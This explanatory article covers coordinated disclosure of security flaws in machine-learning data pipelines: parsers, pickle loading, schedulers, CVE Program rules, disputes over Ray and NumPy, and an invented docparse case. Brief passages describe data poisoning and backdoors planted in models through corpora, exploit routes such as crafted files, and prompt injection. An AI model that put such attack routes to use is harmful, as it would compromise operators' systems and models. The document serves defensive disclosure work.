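# Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities in machine-learning data pipelines

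## How data pipelines are built and how security flaws in them are disclosed

A data pipeline is the chain of software, services and datasets that collects, parses, cleans, labels, stores and delivers the data a machine-learning model learns from. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it, and publishing it once they have had a fair chance to do so. It developed around ordinary software products, where one company usually writes the program, receives the report and releases the fix. A data pipeline rarely has one such company, because the organisation that runs it, the operator, writes only a small part of the code. The rest comes from component providers, who make or maintain the libraries, tools, hosted services and datasets that the operator uses. Component providers are upstream of the operator, and everyone who builds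 on a component or dataset is downstream of it.

### From source to training run

An operator that wants a large body of text to train a language model starts with a crawler, a program that fetches pages and files from other people's servers. The operator may write its own, adapt an open-source one, or download the archives that the non-profit Common Crawl publishes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that books, forums, scientific articles and code repositories usually go in as well, and lists weak provenance and malicious insertion among the main problems of this stage. Anyone who controls a site that the crawler visits can put text into the corpus without breaking into any system. An attacker can use this for data poisoning, which means placing chosen content in training data to change what the trained model does.

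Data sources also change without any attacker. A vendor may change its cleaning procedure, or a crawling service may change how it removes duplicates. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that such a change enters the dataset unnoticed unless the operator recorded the state of the source when it fetched the data. Without that record, the operator will struggle later to distinguish tampering from ordinary changes in the source.

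Many of the files the crawler collects are PDFs, images, office documents or compressed archives, and each format needs a parser. Most of these parsers are open-source libraries, some maintained by one or two volunteers. Parsing is the first stage at which a stranger's file determines what the operator's code does. If a parser doesn't check an image's declared size or a file name stored in an archive, whoever made the file may be able to run code on the parsing machine or overwrite files there.

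The parsed documents then go into storage formats built for reading in bulk. The open-source format Apache Parquet holds plain tables. Python's own pickle format can hold almost any object, and loading a pickle can run code that its author put inside. The Python documentation warns about this, yet pickle is common in machine learning. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) notes that the training framework PyTorch uses it to save models. *From MLOps to MLOops*, the security company JFrog's 2024 study of six open-source machine-learning platforms, distinguishes "inherent" vulnerabilities, which belong to a format by design, as in pickle, from "implementation" vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in one particular program. The distinction matters for disclosure because an implementation vulnerability should get a patch and a public record, while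 nobody issues a patch for an inherent one and users may not know about it.

Next, an engine such as Apache Spark, which spreads a job over many machines, cleans the text by filtering it and removing duplicates, both by web address and by document. Even SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Cleaning jobs need to read the whole corpus and write a new version of it, so an attacker who runs code in one can copy out private or licensed material, or change a filter so that it keeps chosen documents.

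Some data also needs people to label it, score it, or rank two answers. Operators use a labelling tool such as the open-source Label Studio, and often hire annotators through an outside firm. An attacker could change the labels or attack the annotators, whose browsers display content that strangers wrote. JFrog demonstrated a related attack on Jupyter, the notebook program in which many data scientists inspect their data. A script in the output of one cell could add a new cell, fill it with Python code and run it.

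A scheduler, or orchestrator, starts all these jobs in the right order and retries the ones that fail. Apache Airflow is a common choice. Because a scheduler launches the work, it tends to hold credentials for storage, databases and computing clusters, and an attacker who controls it can do nearly anything the operator can. An attacker can also do less noticeable damage. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that changing a routing rule can alter the make-up of a dataset without any change to the sources or the training code.

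Access control on such systems has been poor. JFrog found that the default configurations of Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, three platforms that run pipelines, let anyone with network access run code. Ray, a system for distributing computation, likewise accepted jobs without authenticating the sender. Its maintainers disputed that this was a vulnerability, since they had instructed users in the documentation to keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network. The security firm Oligo found that attackers had exploited the lack of authentication on thousands of servers.

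Versioning tools such as DVC and lakeFS, which companies develop as open source, take snapshots of a dataset so that operators can record exactly which data a training run used. If an attacker can change which snapshot a reference points to, the run uses different data under the same name. If the attacker can delete snapshots, the operator loses the clean copy it would have restored.

The last stage is loading, when the training job reads the finished dataset. A typical component is the Datasets library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download. When JFrog examined the library in 2024, its loading function would by default run a Python script stored with the data in the remote repository. An engineer who thought they were only downloading a table could be running a stranger's code on a machine with access to the training hardware.

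Every stage of a pipeline depends on packages that the operator never chose. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering training and serving as well as data. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages. The whole stack contains about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines in the dependencies for every line in the chosen projects.

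Attackers have used this route. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) lists a compromised PyTorch dependency that in 2022 stole SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to servers. Early in 2026, attackers got into the automated build system of LiteLLM, a library for calling many language models through one interface, and published a backdoored release that collected cloud credentials and SSH keys. Checking the release's signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM's legitimate build system had produced it.

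### What sets these pipelines apart

A pipeline fed by a crawler automatically opens millions of files from strangers, which security teams usually advise people not to do. The machines that process these files also tend to have wide access, because a job that cleans or converts a corpus must be able to read and write it. A modest bug in an image decoder can therefore matter more in a pipeline than on a desktop computer.

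The larger difference is that a pipeline is harder to clean up after the patch. On an ordinary server, the operator installs the fix, changes the passwords and rebuilds the machine from a clean copy. In a pipeline, documents that an attacker altered may remain in the stored corpus and in datasets derived from it, and their effects may remain in the weights of models trained on it. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) compares such damage to logic bombs that lie dormant until something triggers them after deployment. The operator also cannot check for tampering simply by retraining on clean data and comparing the weights, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, two runs of the same training procedure on the same hardware give different weights.

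It is difficult to trace which models were trained on a compromised dataset. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion image-text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The observatory recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models trained on the dataset. Nobody could list those models, because no software tracked what people had built from it. LAION-5B had not been hacked, but an operator who discovered an attacker's changes in a widely copied dataset would have the same problem identifying the affected models.

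CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concluded that patches for flaws in models often close the hole only partly and at considerable cost, so more of the burden falls on users. Maintainers can usually fix a faulty parser completely, but CSET's conclusion may well apply to whatever the parser let through.

### Flaw, weakness, vulnerability, incident

Reports are misdirected because people use these words loosely. "Flaw" is the broadest term and covers any mistake in a component, including one whose consequences nobody has worked out yet.

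A weakness is a type of mistake, and the non-profit MITRE catalogues such types in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. One entry in the catalogue, CWE-22, covers programs that fail to keep a file path inside the intended folder. A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a particular product that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

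NIST, the US standards agency, defines an incident as an event that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. Ray's open job interface was a flaw that its finders called a vulnerability and its maintainers did not, but the attacks on Ray servers were clearly incidents. The component provider should fix a vulnerability, while the operator whose systems the attacker entered should investigate the incident, and a pipeline can easily need both at once.

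### The ordinary sequence of disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes it later. The private report comes first because immediate publication would give attackers the details before users have a fix to install. Publication still follows because, if everyone who knew of the flaw kept it secret, the maker would have little reason to hurry and users would stay exposed to any attacker who found it independently.

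The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures since 1988, as its *CERT Guide to CVD* records. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the work into six phases, adapted from an international standard. With the assignment of a public identifier as a separate step, the usual order is this:

1. A finder discovers the flaw. The finder may be a person, a team or an AI system.
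2. The finder reports it privately to the component provider, or to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between several affected parties. From here on the parties normally observe an embargo, an agreed period in which they keep the flaw private while someone prepares a fix.
3. The provider validates the report, usually by reproducing the problem, and decides how urgent it is.
4. The provider develops and tests a fix. Where no patch is possible, it works out some other mitigation, such as a change of settings.
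5. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns a CVE ID, the public identifier of that one vulnerability, and prepares a CVE record, the structured entry that describes it.
6. The parties publish. The provider normally issues an advisory that tells users what is wrong and what to do, and the CNA publishes the record.
7. Operators deploy the fix.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The guide advises providers to share a fix with the finder before release, so that the finder can confirm that it works. It also advises against silent fixes, where a provider repairs a flaw but leaves it out of the release notes. Users are far less likely to install an update if they haven't been told it matters.

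CERT/CC notes that the phases of disclosure can occur out of sequence or repeat within one case, for example when each recipient of a report has to validate it independently. Repeated validation is close to normal for a bug in a shared parser, because the library's maintainers can confirm that the bug exists, but only the operators can find out what a malicious file could have reached on their own machines.

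CERT/CC calls the component provider the "vendor" and the operator the "deployer". It also distinguishes the finder of a flaw from the reporter, since the person who discovers a flaw does not always report it. One organisation can hold several roles. A hosted service that runs an open-source library on its customers' files is a deployer of the library and a vendor to its customers, so it has to receive a disclosure about the library and then make one to its customers.

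The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a CNA as an organisation with authority to assign CVE IDs and publish records within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers covering their own products; others are open-source foundations, research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. The CVE Program does not require them to follow any particular disclosure policy. A CVE ID shows that a CNA has identified and numbered a vulnerability, but not whether the parties handled its disclosure well.

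CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as a process in which participants repeatedly ask what they should do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know. A company can use its customer list to identify who needs to know about a flaw in its own product, but the maintainers of a free library that anyone can download have no such list.

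### The early studies

In 2016, Stevens, Hong and colleagues ran into these difficulties while looking for exploitable bugs in machine-learning software (*Summoning Demons*, 2017). They used a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many variations of a file and records which ones crash it. A wrong prediction doesn't cause a crash, so they modified the target program to suppress crashes from parsing and to crash deliberately whenever OpenCV, a widely used image library, failed to find the face in a portrait. After 10.1 million variations, the fuzzer produced a valid JPEG that Google Photos displayed as an obvious face, but OpenCV decoded the image incorrectly and did not detect the face.

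They found seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur (a program that groups malware samples by behaviour), one in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and one in libarchive, which Malheur used to unpack files. The libarchive bug let an attacker run code using a crafted archive, and its maintainers fixed it in May 2016. Some of the demonstrations were easier than a real attack would be. For instance, the one that corrupted Malheur's data in memory ran with a standard operating-system protection switched off.

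The team disclosed five vulnerabilities and obtained three CVE IDs, all for bugs that allowed code execution or a denial of service. Bugs that caused a wrong prediction or a wrong grouping got no identifier, and maintainers marked many of them WONTFIX. The team also could not say who should fix some of the bugs, such as whether Malheur's maintainers should be responsible for mistakes in libarchive.

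In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) examined three deep-learning frameworks. TensorFlow relied on 97 Python modules, Caffe on 137 libraries and Torch on 48 Lua modules. The team found dozens of flaws and listed 15 with CVE IDs. All 15 were in packages the frameworks depended on, 11 of them in OpenCV.

An attacker could exploit one of the OpenCV bugs with a crafted BMP image. A BMP file declares how many colours its palette contains. OpenCV reserved room for 256 but copied in as many as the file declared, so a file that declared more could overwrite neighbouring memory. The team used such an image to get a remote shell, meaning command-line control of the machine, through a sample classification program supplied with Caffe. It is unknown how many production systems had the same exposure. The team also noticed that a framework and an ordinary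 image viewer could decode the same file differently, so a person checking training images by eye might approve a picture that the model never receives.

Machine-learning projects still depend on other people's packages. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 open-source language-model projects and the 482 Python packages they import. Of the projects that publish a list of required packages, 75.8% listed at least one version with a known vulnerability. Half of the vulnerabilities in these packages had gone undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally. Only 17.3% of the projects had accepted any code change that dealt with a vulnerability.

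The 75.8% figure probably overstates the immediate danger, since a project can list a vulnerable package without ever calling the faulty code. The 56-month figure is harder to discount, because a pipeline may have processed files for more than four years with a security flaw that nobody had announced.

### The docparse case

The docparse case is invented, but its details are ordinary. docparse is an open-source library that turns PDF files into text. Two volunteers maintain it in their spare time, with no company behind it, and the project is not a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA).

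A PDF can carry other files as attachments. docparse unpacks them into a temporary working folder, using the names given in the PDF without checking them. A name that begins with "../" points to the folder above, so a crafted PDF can make docparse overwrite any file it has permission to write. Version 2.0 introduced the faulty code, fourteen months before anyone reported it. Real software has had comparable bugs. In 2024 SecurityWeek reported an arbitrary file write in MLflow, a popular tool for tracking models, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

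Three organisations use the docparse library. Operator A builds a training corpus and runs docparse every night on PDFs from a web crawl. The machines that run it can also write to the corpus and to the folder of scripts that A's scheduler runs. Hosted ingestion service B converts documents for paying customers, who see only B's interface and cannot tell that it uses docparse. Labelling firm C uses docparse to prepare clients' PDFs for its annotators. An engineer pasted a copy of the library into C's own tool, so C's package manager does not list it.

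The finder is an independent researcher who was testing PDF libraries with malformed files. She has a small PDF that writes a harmless text file outside the working folder. She knows from A's public documentation that A uses docparse, and has never heard of B or C. She has no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw, but she cannot rule it out.

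## Deciding whether a problem is a vulnerability, and whose it is

Before reporting a problem, a finder has to work out whether it is a vulnerability and who could fix it. Both can be hard to determine in a data pipeline, because the same dangerous behaviour may come from a bug in a library, a file format working as designed, or the operator's configuration. The CVE Program's rules for its CNAs are the nearest thing to a common standard. They govern only the assignment of CVE IDs, and a maintainer is free to fix a problem that doesn't qualify for one. But a finder who knows the rules can predict most of the objections a maintainer will raise.

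### How the CVE Program decides

The current rules are version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026. Older articles tend to cite version 4.0, which the CVE Program approved in May 2024, and some rule numbers have changed. The rule on insecure defaults, for instance, was 4.1.4 and is now 4.1.3. In both versions, "must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice. Most of the rules that matter for pipelines are recommendations, so two CNAs can reach different answers about the same problem without either breaking a rule.

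The program's definition starts with the usual idea of an exploitable weakness in a specific product, then adds conditions or behaviour that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The policy is whatever the product is supposed to prevent, written down or not. Arguments about vulnerabilities therefore often concern documentation, because a maintainer who has warned users about a danger can say they never promised that the product would prevent it.

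A problem with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability (4.1.2). For example, a parser that drops every footnote damages a training corpus but doesn't help an attacker. Getting past an imperfect filter should not normally count either (4.1.6). Operators use classifiers to remove spam and scanners to look for dangerous code in pickle files, and both are known to miss things. A spam page that a classifier scores as clean text therefore gets no ID. But if a scanner skipped every file with an unusual extension, that specific mistake in the scanner probably should get an ID.

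Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities (4.1.3). Version 4.0 had only one sentence on this, and version 4.2.0 adds several qualifications. A default should count if its security behaviour is surprising or poorly documented, or if it lets an attacker exploit the product directly. However, a CNA may now decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is "consistently well-documented and widely-known" (4.1.3.4). The CVE Program warns that decisions about defaults may draw more disputes than others. If an authorised user changes a default setting, and the effects of the change are well documented or commonly understood, the result should not count (4.1.3.5). An example is an operator turning off the login page on its own scheduler.

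Whether malicious software counts as a vulnerability depends on whether it began as a legitimate product. General-purpose code written to do harm, such as a password-stealing package whose name imitates a popular library's, must not count (4.1.7). A legitimate product that an attacker has modified, such as the backdoored LiteLLM release of early 2026, may count (4.1.8). An ID is more useful in the second case because people who trust the project need to know which release to remove.

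Several rules help to decide whose vulnerability it is. Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same code share one ID (4.2.13). Updating a library to remove a vulnerability does not create a new vulnerability in the product that uses the library, and the product's advisory should cite the library's ID (4.1.11). If a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's feature, the CNA has to determine whether the feature can be used safely (4.2.14). If it can, each program that uses it unsafely gets its own ID. If it can't, a single ID covers the problem everywhere.

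CNAs must not decide whether to assign an ID solely on the type of technology, and the rule names artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples (4.2.3). At a workshop for CNAs, the people who wrote the rules listed this among their three biggest changes (CVE Program, 2024). A CNA therefore cannot reject a report merely because it concerns an AI product, and a finder cannot demand an ID for that reason. Many flaws in AI data products are ordinary software flaws. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* for June 2026 describes one in ChromaDB, a database that AI applications search. Any logged-in user who had the identifier of another customer's collection could read, change or delete its contents.

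CNAs should not assign IDs to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available (4.2.10). Much of a typical pipeline is in-house code, so a serious vulnerability there may never enter the public list.

The table applies these rules to six common cases.

| Problem | Example | Does it qualify for a CVE ID? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser bug | A crafted PDF overwrites files outside the working folder | Yes; products that share the code share the ID (4.2.13) | The component provider fixes it and operators deploy the fix |
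| Unsafe default | A newly installed platform runs jobs for anyone on the network | Usually; a CNA may refuse if the default is well documented and widely known (4.1.3) | The provider changes the default; operators restrict access meanwhile |
| Documented unsafe loader | A function loads pickle files and its manual warns against untrusted ones | Usually not for the function; yes for a public program that feeds it strangers' files (4.2.14) | The developer of the calling program |
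| Operator's misconfiguration | An operator makes a private storage folder public | No (4.1.3.5) | The operator, which should also check for an incident |
| Trojanised package | An attacker adds a backdoor to a release of a real library | Possibly (4.1.8); no if the package was malicious from the start (4.1.7) | The provider withdraws the release; operators that installed it investigate |
| Poisoned dataset | An attacker alters documents in a published dataset | Unsettled; 4.1.8 is the closest rule | The dataset's maintainers, and operators that trained on it |

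The last row is unsettled because the rules never mention datasets. If an attacker broke into a repository and edited the files, a CNA could reasonably treat the dataset as a product modified to become malicious. The rule is harder to apply when the attacker put the text on a website and waited for a crawler to collect it, because nobody modified the dataset after publication and its maintainers collected what they said they would.

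### The verdict on docparse

The docparse flaw is a vulnerability because it is an instance of a known weakness, CWE-22, in a public product, and an attacker can exploit it with a crafted PDF to overwrite files. The maintainers never promised in writing that docparse would keep attachments inside the working folder, but anyone who runs a PDF-to-text library would assume that it does. The faulty behaviour is not a setting, so the exceptions for documented defaults and user changes do not apply.

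This might have been less clear if the documentation had told users to open only trusted PDFs, because the maintainers could then argue that crafted files were outside the library's security policy. That argument would be weak for any tool used mainly to read other people's files. A CNA that still cannot decide, after a good-faith effort, whether a problem is a vulnerability should assign an ID anyway under rule 4.4.3, so that people have a name for the problem while they argue about it.

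This case involves one vulnerability, and it belongs to the two volunteers who maintain docparse, because they control the code that everyone else copied or installed. B's hosted service contains that code, so it shares docparse's ID, which B should cite when it tells its customers. A's pipeline and C's annotation tool have never been publicly available, so neither needs its own entry. Both companies still have to fix their systems, and C has to patch its pasted copy by hand because no package manager will update it.

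A also has a problem that no docparse release can fix. Its parsing machines can write to the folder of scripts that its scheduler runs, so an attacker could use a crafted PDF to replace one of those scripts with their own. The permission is part of A's own configuration, so A can remove it without waiting for a patch. The researcher cannot see this permission from outside.

B could also have its own vulnerability. Suppose it ran all its customers' documents under one account, so that one customer's file could overwrite another's output. B could fix that independently of docparse, and CNAs should give independently fixable vulnerabilities different IDs (4.2.11).

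### Documented danger: pickle and Ray

People agree that loading a stranger's pickle file is dangerous, but disagree about whether a library that loads one has a vulnerability. NumPy, the array library that most scientific Python code uses, received CVE-2019-6446 because its `load` function unpickled Python objects by default. The argument for the CVE was that someone who opens a file of numbers does not expect it to run code. Those who disputed it answered that loading Python objects from trusted sources is a legitimate use.

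CVE-2020-13091 was assigned to the table-handling library pandas because its `read_pickle` function can run commands hidden in an untrusted file. The objection in this case was that the documentation describes the function as unsafe and leaves its safe use to the caller. Both records are marked "disputed".

The two cases look different under the current rules. NumPy loaded pickles by default, which was surprising because a user could trigger this without choosing pickle. Its maintainers turned the default off in version 1.16.3. When a provider changes a default to address a vulnerability, CNAs should agree that the vulnerability existed (4.1.3.6). But someone who calls pandas' `read_pickle` has explicitly chosen to load a pickle. The objection to the pandas record is therefore stronger, and a program that passes files from the internet to `read_pickle` would be a better target for the vulnerability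 report.

In February 2026 HiddenLayer published CVE-2026-3071, a flaw in the language-processing library Flair. Flair loaded models through PyTorch with a safety option, `weights_only`, set to false, which made PyTorch fall back on pickle. The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigned the ID to Flair because PyTorch offered a safer way to load the file and Flair did not use it.

Opinion on pickle could still shift. Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities when technology or attitudes change, and gives the example of unencrypted network protocols, which engineers once accepted as normal but later saw as flaws. Attitudes to loading pickles by default may be changing in the same way.

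The dispute over Ray's open job interface (CVE-2023-48022) had worse consequences. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, reasoned that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so the surrounding network has to protect it, as the documentation said. On this view, an operator who exposes Ray to the internet has misconfigured it.

Those who considered it a vulnerability pointed out that the interface was open by default and that an attacker needed no other flaw to take over the machine. Operators often make networking mistakes, and a login would have limited the damage. Oligo, which found the attacks, also argued that many scanning tools omitted the flaw because its status was disputed, so operators who relied on those tools did not know they were exposed. Anyscale later released a tool for checking whether a cluster's ports were open to the internet.

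Under version 4.2.0, a CNA could cite a rule for or against assigning an ID. A default that enables direct exploitation should count as a vulnerability, but one that is both well documented and widely known may be exempt. Ray's documentation was clear, but the thousands of exposed servers suggest that the danger was not widely known, so the case for an ID seems stronger. The new wording does not reopen the old record, though, because the CVE Program does not apply rule changes retroactively.

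A newer policy, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, might lead to the opposite result. It sets extra conditions for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Participants should not assign an ID if untrusted input can reach the product only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real security relevance. This would spare maintainers many theoretical reports. But Ray's maker did not support internet-facing servers, and attackers broke into thousands of them. A participant who followed the condition literally could not have assigned the Ray flaw an ID.

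### What happens when the parties disagree

Anyone may dispute a CNA's decision, and the parties should try to settle the matter themselves before starting the formal procedure (4.6). If a published record remains contested, the CNA adds a "disputed" tag and an explanation. Some of these records stay disputed permanently. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October show that its governing board was divided over how to handle them. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision. Others preferred to show both sides in the record and let users judge by their own circumstances.

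The Ray case supports showing both sides of a dispute, because the right response depended on how each operator had set up its network. But this only helps operators who see the explanation and understand it, and those whose scanners leave out disputed records will see neither side.

A dispute can also begin before any record exists. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January describe an anonymised case in which a vendor's CNA did not regard a reported problem in open-source software as a vulnerability. On the researcher's behalf, a second CNA raised the matter with MITRE, which oversees part of the program, and eventually published the record itself. The board clarified that the often-quoted 72 hours for assigning an ID start when a CNA has determined that a vulnerability exists, so a finder who counts from the day of the report will expect an answer too early.

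Some disputes start with a poor report. In July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, with more than 700 people registered. Participants said they were seeing more ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities, and more findings that ignored what a product was designed to trust (CVE Program, 2026). Many of these reports looked professional even when they were wrong. One panellist said that project documentation, such as a security policy file, gave AI systems better context and improved their findings. Maintainers who document which inputs their software is meant to handle safely will also help human finders.

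### Flaws in the model itself

The rules work reasonably well for parsers, loaders and schedulers. They give much less clear guidance on a trained model that misreads an altered image, reveals its training data or follows a hidden instruction. In 2016, Stevens and colleagues reported bugs that caused wrong predictions but got no identifiers for them, and people still disagree about whether such flaws belong in the CVE system.

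NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that AI models mostly should not get CVE IDs. An ID is useful when it names a specific weakness that somebody can fix. Almost any model will give up information or make mistakes if attackers can query it without limit, so an ID for one model would only describe a weakness that nearly all models share. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, an attack in which someone slips database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for passing the commands on. Similarly, an application that uses a model should limit who can query it and what it returns.

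NVIDIA proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether a vulnerability ID for that particular model would help users find and fix the problem. Malicious code in a pickled model fails both, because converting the file to a safe format removes the danger, and any ID should be assigned to the framework that loaded the file.

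NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data leaves it in a particular set of weights, which users can identify and stop using. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where the data came from will often work better than assigning a CVE ID. For pipelines, this exception matters more than the rest of the argument. If someone used the docparse flaw to alter A's corpus, and A then released a model with a backdoor, patching docparse would not protect the people running that model. They would need a way to learn which model to stop using.

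Researchers connected with CERT/CC had earlier considered the opposite approach, giving CVE IDs to flaws in machine learning. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues used a thought experiment to follow the consequences from discovery through to response, for both learning algorithms and individual trained models. Their best argument is that CVE IDs could help academic researchers, who knew a great deal about how learning algorithms fail, reach the people who run systems built on them. The researchers had no clear channel to those people, but security teams already watch for CVE IDs.

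This answers part of NVIDIA's objection, because a warning that applies to every model may still be new to an operator. But no single maker can release a fix for a flaw in a general learning method, and the operator may have nothing to install.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a separate system. They observe that many harmful failures of a model, such as biased decisions, are not security problems, so a process built around attackers will miss them. A developer would publish an extended model card, a document that sets out what the model is for and how it should behave, and finders could report departures from the card. An automated process would help verify reports, an independent panel would settle disagreements, and the agreed scope could expand as people discovered new kinds of failure.

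This proposal's strength is that it provides a stated standard for judging models, which usually lack one. The independent panel would also prevent the developer from simply rejecting a report, as Anyscale did with Ray. The drawback is that security teams would have to follow a second system, and a poisoned model that came from a hacked parser would fall under both systems.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards inside trusted frameworks such as the CVE Program. The security company wants protection for AI and ordinary software to develop together because models are becoming part of critical systems. Using existing frameworks is also practical, since organisations already have tools and staff that process CVE records, and the operators of a new database would have to persuade all of them to connect to it. But before the existing frameworks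 can take in AI flaws, somebody has to decide which flaws qualify.

The boundary may already be less clear than these positions imply. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a group of AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. NVIDIA would exclude most of the adversarial AI category from the CVE list.

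### The unfinished playbook

The CVE Program set up an AI Working Group to clarify its position. In January 2025 the group was drafting a document for the board, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January. Later that month the group reported on a survey asking its members in which specific cases they would assign a CVE ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". If the group's members disagreed about specific cases, individual CNAs probably will too.

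By the end of April the group had a first draft of an "AI Playbook" to review, along with a proposal for adding AI tags to CVE records (CVE Program, 2025). On 1 October it presented a draft to the board, written for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft concentrated on unsafe model loading and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's view. Board members asked the group to distinguish more precisely between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and had not yet decided whether to publish the text as a white paper or a blog post.

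The program does not appear to have published the playbook since. The playbook is absent from the notes of the program's July 2026 forum and from the list of supporting documents in the August 2026 rules. For now, CNAs rely on the general rules and their own judgement.

Some organizations have written their own policies. OpenAI (2025) assigns IDs to flaws that outsiders report in its products. It generally assigns an ID to a flaw in software it distributes, but generally not to one on its own servers. It excludes misconfigurations and any flaw it does not consider exploitable and important. It also excludes problems of model behaviour, such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which people can report through other channels.

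The distinction between distributed software and servers makes sense for most online services, because when only the company can install a fix, customers have nothing to patch and little use for an ID. This distinction works less well for a service that processes data. If hosted ingestion service B repaired docparse on its own servers and told nobody, its customers would still have the documents B converted while the flaw was open, and might be training models on them. Those customers would need to assess their risk and act, and under rule 4.2.2.2, CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign an ID when people other than the supplier need to do either.

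## Writing the report and sending it to the right place

Once a finder knows who is responsible for the vulnerability, they need a private way to reach them. Companies that sell software often publish an address for their security team, but many components of a data pipeline come from volunteers who may never have received a security report. In 2026, several services that handled reports for such projects closed or restricted access.

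### Finding a recipient

It usually makes sense to report a vulnerability first to the people who maintain the code, because they can fix it, and to involve outsiders only if that fails. CERT/CC gives the same advice to people who ask for its help.

The project's security policy is the first place to look. On GitHub, this is a file named SECURITY.md in the repository's main, "docs" or ".github" folder, as GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022) explains. Maintainers use the file to name a contact and explain how they handle reports, and a finder who follows it is more likely to get a quick and confidential response. But many small projects have no policy, and an old one may list an address that nobody reads.

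The next place to check is the provider's website. CISA and its partner agencies recommend that suppliers publish a security.txt file, which lists security contacts and policies in a standard format. The file must include an expiry date, so a finder can see whether the details are likely to be current. It works well for a hosted service whose code is not public, but doesn't help with a library that has no website. At a large company, the listed contact may be responsible for the website rather than the product.

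If neither file exists, the code host may offer a private channel. GitHub has a form for reporting a flaw to a project's maintainers, who can then discuss it and draft an advisory privately. This suits small projects because they don't have to set up anything else. However, maintainers have to switch the form on, and some busy projects need more than it offers. The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl moved their security reports to GitHub at the end of January 2026, expecting it to work for them as it had for many other projects. Within a month, they called the move a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports (curl, 2026).

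If a project has no private reporting channel, the finder can email a maintainer at the address in the package's metadata, or open a public issue that asks for a private contact without describing the flaw. GitHub notes that people sometimes put the details in a public issue instead, where attackers can read them.

Some providers run a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports. It is worth checking for one when the flaw is in a company's product or hosted service, because the company will normally have staff to assess reports. These programmes often don't cover open-source code. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, for instance, excludes most open-source repositories and refers finders to each repository's SECURITY.md.

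Programmes may also restrict who can report. The team behind Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January and could not keep up with the rise in poor ones. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) introduced a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score that reflects the quality of a reporter's earlier reports. Newcomers without a score now have to contact the team through a chat workspace. Finders should check the rules on publication before submitting. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* advise people who intend any public disclosure to stay out of private programmes.

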